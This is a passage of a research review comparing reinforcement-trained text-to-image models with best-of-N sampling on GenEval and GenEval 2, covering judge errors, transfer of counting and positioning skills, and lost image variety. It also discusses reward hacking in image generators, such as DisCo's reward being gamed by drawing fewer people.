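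| Judge | Untrained model, best of 16 | Trained model, one image | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| Detector with GenEval's rules | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

The automatic judges erred in opposite directions. Qwen3-VL-8B passed 34.7% of the selected images that people judged wrong, but only 18.8% of the wrong images from the trained model. A model of the same general type had chosen each selected image from 16 candidates, so the wrong ones tended to have errors that such models miss.

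This is direct evidence that selection concentrates a judge's errors. It doesn't show that those errors caused the reversal Wang and Ying found, because Wang and Ying selected from N images for both models. To cause the reversal, the errors would have to favour the untrained model more, perhaps because its images are more varied. Nobody has tested that with human labels on GenEval 2.

In Bhatnagar's study, the untrained model did not overtake the trained one when both drew the same number of images. An image counted as correct only if both automatic judges passed it, and the comparison assumes the best image is always found. The trained model's lead fell from 26.8 points with one image to 11.8 with 32. On the 156 hardest prompts, it still led by 14.1 points with 128 images. The lead may have lasted because these prompts follow the training templates much more closely than GenEval 2's do.

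### What carried over and what did not

Bhatnagar's average combines very different results for prompts that ask for a position, such as one object left of another, and prompts that don't. The table shows the untrained model's lead in human judgments, in points, when its chosen image is compared with a single image from a trained model.

| How the untrained model's image was chosen | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
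|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, from 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| The same, on a new draw of images | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| The two automatic judges, from 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, from 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The last row may overstate the untrained model's performance somewhat, because a person checked its images one by one. The difference between prompts with and without a position still appears in every row. For prompts without a position, a set of about three images from the untrained model included a correct one as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. For prompts with a position, eight images from the untrained model included a correct one for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%.

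Training clearly improved the model's positioning of objects, not just its scores from GenEval's detector. On position prompts with objects outside the detector's vocabulary, people judged 89.5% of the trained model's images correct, compared with 52.6% of the best-of-16 images, though there were only 19 such prompts. Most of the gain comes from the early sampling steps, which settle the layout. When Bhatnagar used the trained model for the first 8 of 40 steps and the untrained model for the rest, on 33 prompts where training had helped a lot, 89% of the gain remained.

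Counting skill carried over less well to prompts for two kinds of object, each with its own number. People judged 18.3% of the trained model's images correct, compared with 36.7% of the best-of-16 images from the untrained model. Automatic judges rated single images from the untrained model correct 9.9% of the time, so training helped, but less than choosing the best of 16 images did. Flow-GRPO's training prompts specify a number for only one kind of object.

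Taking more samples from the untrained model can't always substitute for training. With 128 attempts at each prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the untrained model didn't, and the reverse was true of 3. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model solved 10 of those 20. Most of the other 10 combined a relative position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza.

### Weak transfer, lost variety and suiting the detector

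A small gain on GenEval 2 doesn't by itself show reward hacking, because a model that had actually learned to place two objects and count to four would also struggle to draw seven metal flamingos behind a sheep. GenEval 2 doesn't use GenEval's detector, so it can't show whether the trained model's GenEval images exploit that detector's mistakes.

Both studies also measured the loss of variety, a separate effect. Wang and Ying averaged LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, over all pairs of images for the same prompt.

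| Model | Untrained | Ordinary training | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.698 | 0.576 | 0.645 |
| BAGEL | 0.631 | 0.548 | 0.583 |

Using a different measure, Bhatnagar found that 32 images for one prompt amounted to 4.3 clearly different images from the untrained model and 3.1 from the Flow-GRPO model. Similar images give Best-of-N less to choose from, but a model can lose variety among its bad images and still produce its best ones. Lost variety can't fully explain the reversal, because QUPO's models also produced less varied images than the untrained models and still matched or beat them at large N.

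Bhatnagar's human labels allow a more direct test for exploitation. If training had taught the model to fool a detector, a detector should pass more of the images that humans labeled wrong. OWLv2, applying GenEval's rules, passed 9.4% of the trained model's wrong images and 13.6% of the wrong best-of-16 images. This gives no sign of exploitation through wrong images, but OWLv2 wasn't used in training, so the test could have missed errors specific to GenEval's own detector.

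The difference came from the correct images, of which OWLv2 passed 89.7% for the trained model and 78.9% for best-of-16. On the 258 prompts with GenEval's objects, the gap was wider with GenEval's official code and Flow-GRPO's training reward, which passed 81% to 86% of the trained model's correct images but only 56% to 70% of the correct best-of-16 images. This fits the suspicion that a model must learn which correct images the checker accepts to get a very high GenEval score.

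Most of the unevenness came from prompts with colours. It persisted when Bhatnagar replaced the CLIP colour classifier with one trained elsewhere, so the trained model has not merely learned CLIP's quirks. The trained model's objects fill 17% of the image on average, compared with 30% for the untrained model's, so it isn't drawing larger objects to help the detector. This comparison doesn't cleanly measure what training changed, because a vision-language model had selected the untrained images.

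Bhatnagar also tested a Flow-GRPO model trained without the KL penalty. It was less accurate on the new prompts and no longer beat best-of-16. The penalty therefore seems to help skills carry over to new prompts as well as preserve image quality.

### Training for different faces

A model can also improve on GenEval 2 without any GenEval prompts in training. Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, trained FLUX.1-dev to draw groups of people who don't share one face. Their method, DisCo, uses Flow-GRPO's code with 30,000 prompts for groups of two to seven people. The reward adds up four scores:

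- 1 minus the similarity of the two most alike faces in the image,
- a score for faces that differ from those in the group's other images,
- 1 if a face detector finds exactly the requested number of people and 0 otherwise,
- the image's rating from HPSv3, a human-preference model.

The last two terms were responses to reward hacking. On FLUX.1-Krea, a related model, training on the first term alone raised the share of images with no repeated face from 45.8% to 78.6%, but the share with the right number of people fell from 73.6% to 66.2%. Drawing fewer people makes it easier to score well, since seven faces form 21 pairs that might look alike and five faces form only 10. Adding the count term raised the share with the right number to 81.1%. The faces then tended to appear in an unnatural grid, which HPSv3 helped to prevent.

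The researchers measured counts with the same face detector in training and testing, so GenEval 2 provides a useful outside check.

| GenEval 2 skill | FLUX.1-dev | After DisCo |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 89.2 | 94.5 |
| Attributes | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| Counts | 53.9 | 58.7 |
| Positions | 41.5 | 45.1 |
| Verbs | 19.0 | 27.2 |
| Overall | 24.6 | 27.6 |

The better counts suggest that some of what the model learned about people carries over to other objects. The gain on verbs is harder to explain, because GenEval 2 uses verbs only between animals. Borse and colleagues credit HPSv3 with improving the model's general ability to follow prompts. But preference training doesn't reliably do that, since Flow-GRPO's PickScore model got worse on GenEval. Borse and colleagues also report no GenEval 2 scores for runs without HPSv3.

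The overall gain of 3.0 points is smaller than Flow-GRPO's gain of 5.5 on a different generator, and it could be partly chance. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* reports that a GenEval 2 score with one image per prompt varies by 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. If DisCo's two scores varied that much, their difference would typically vary by 1.8 to 3.4 points.

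*APT* (2026) takes no training prompts from any of its five test benchmarks, which include GenEval and GenEval 2, and reports improvements on several of them from a single training run. Any GenEval gain from such a run can't come from training on the benchmark's own templates.
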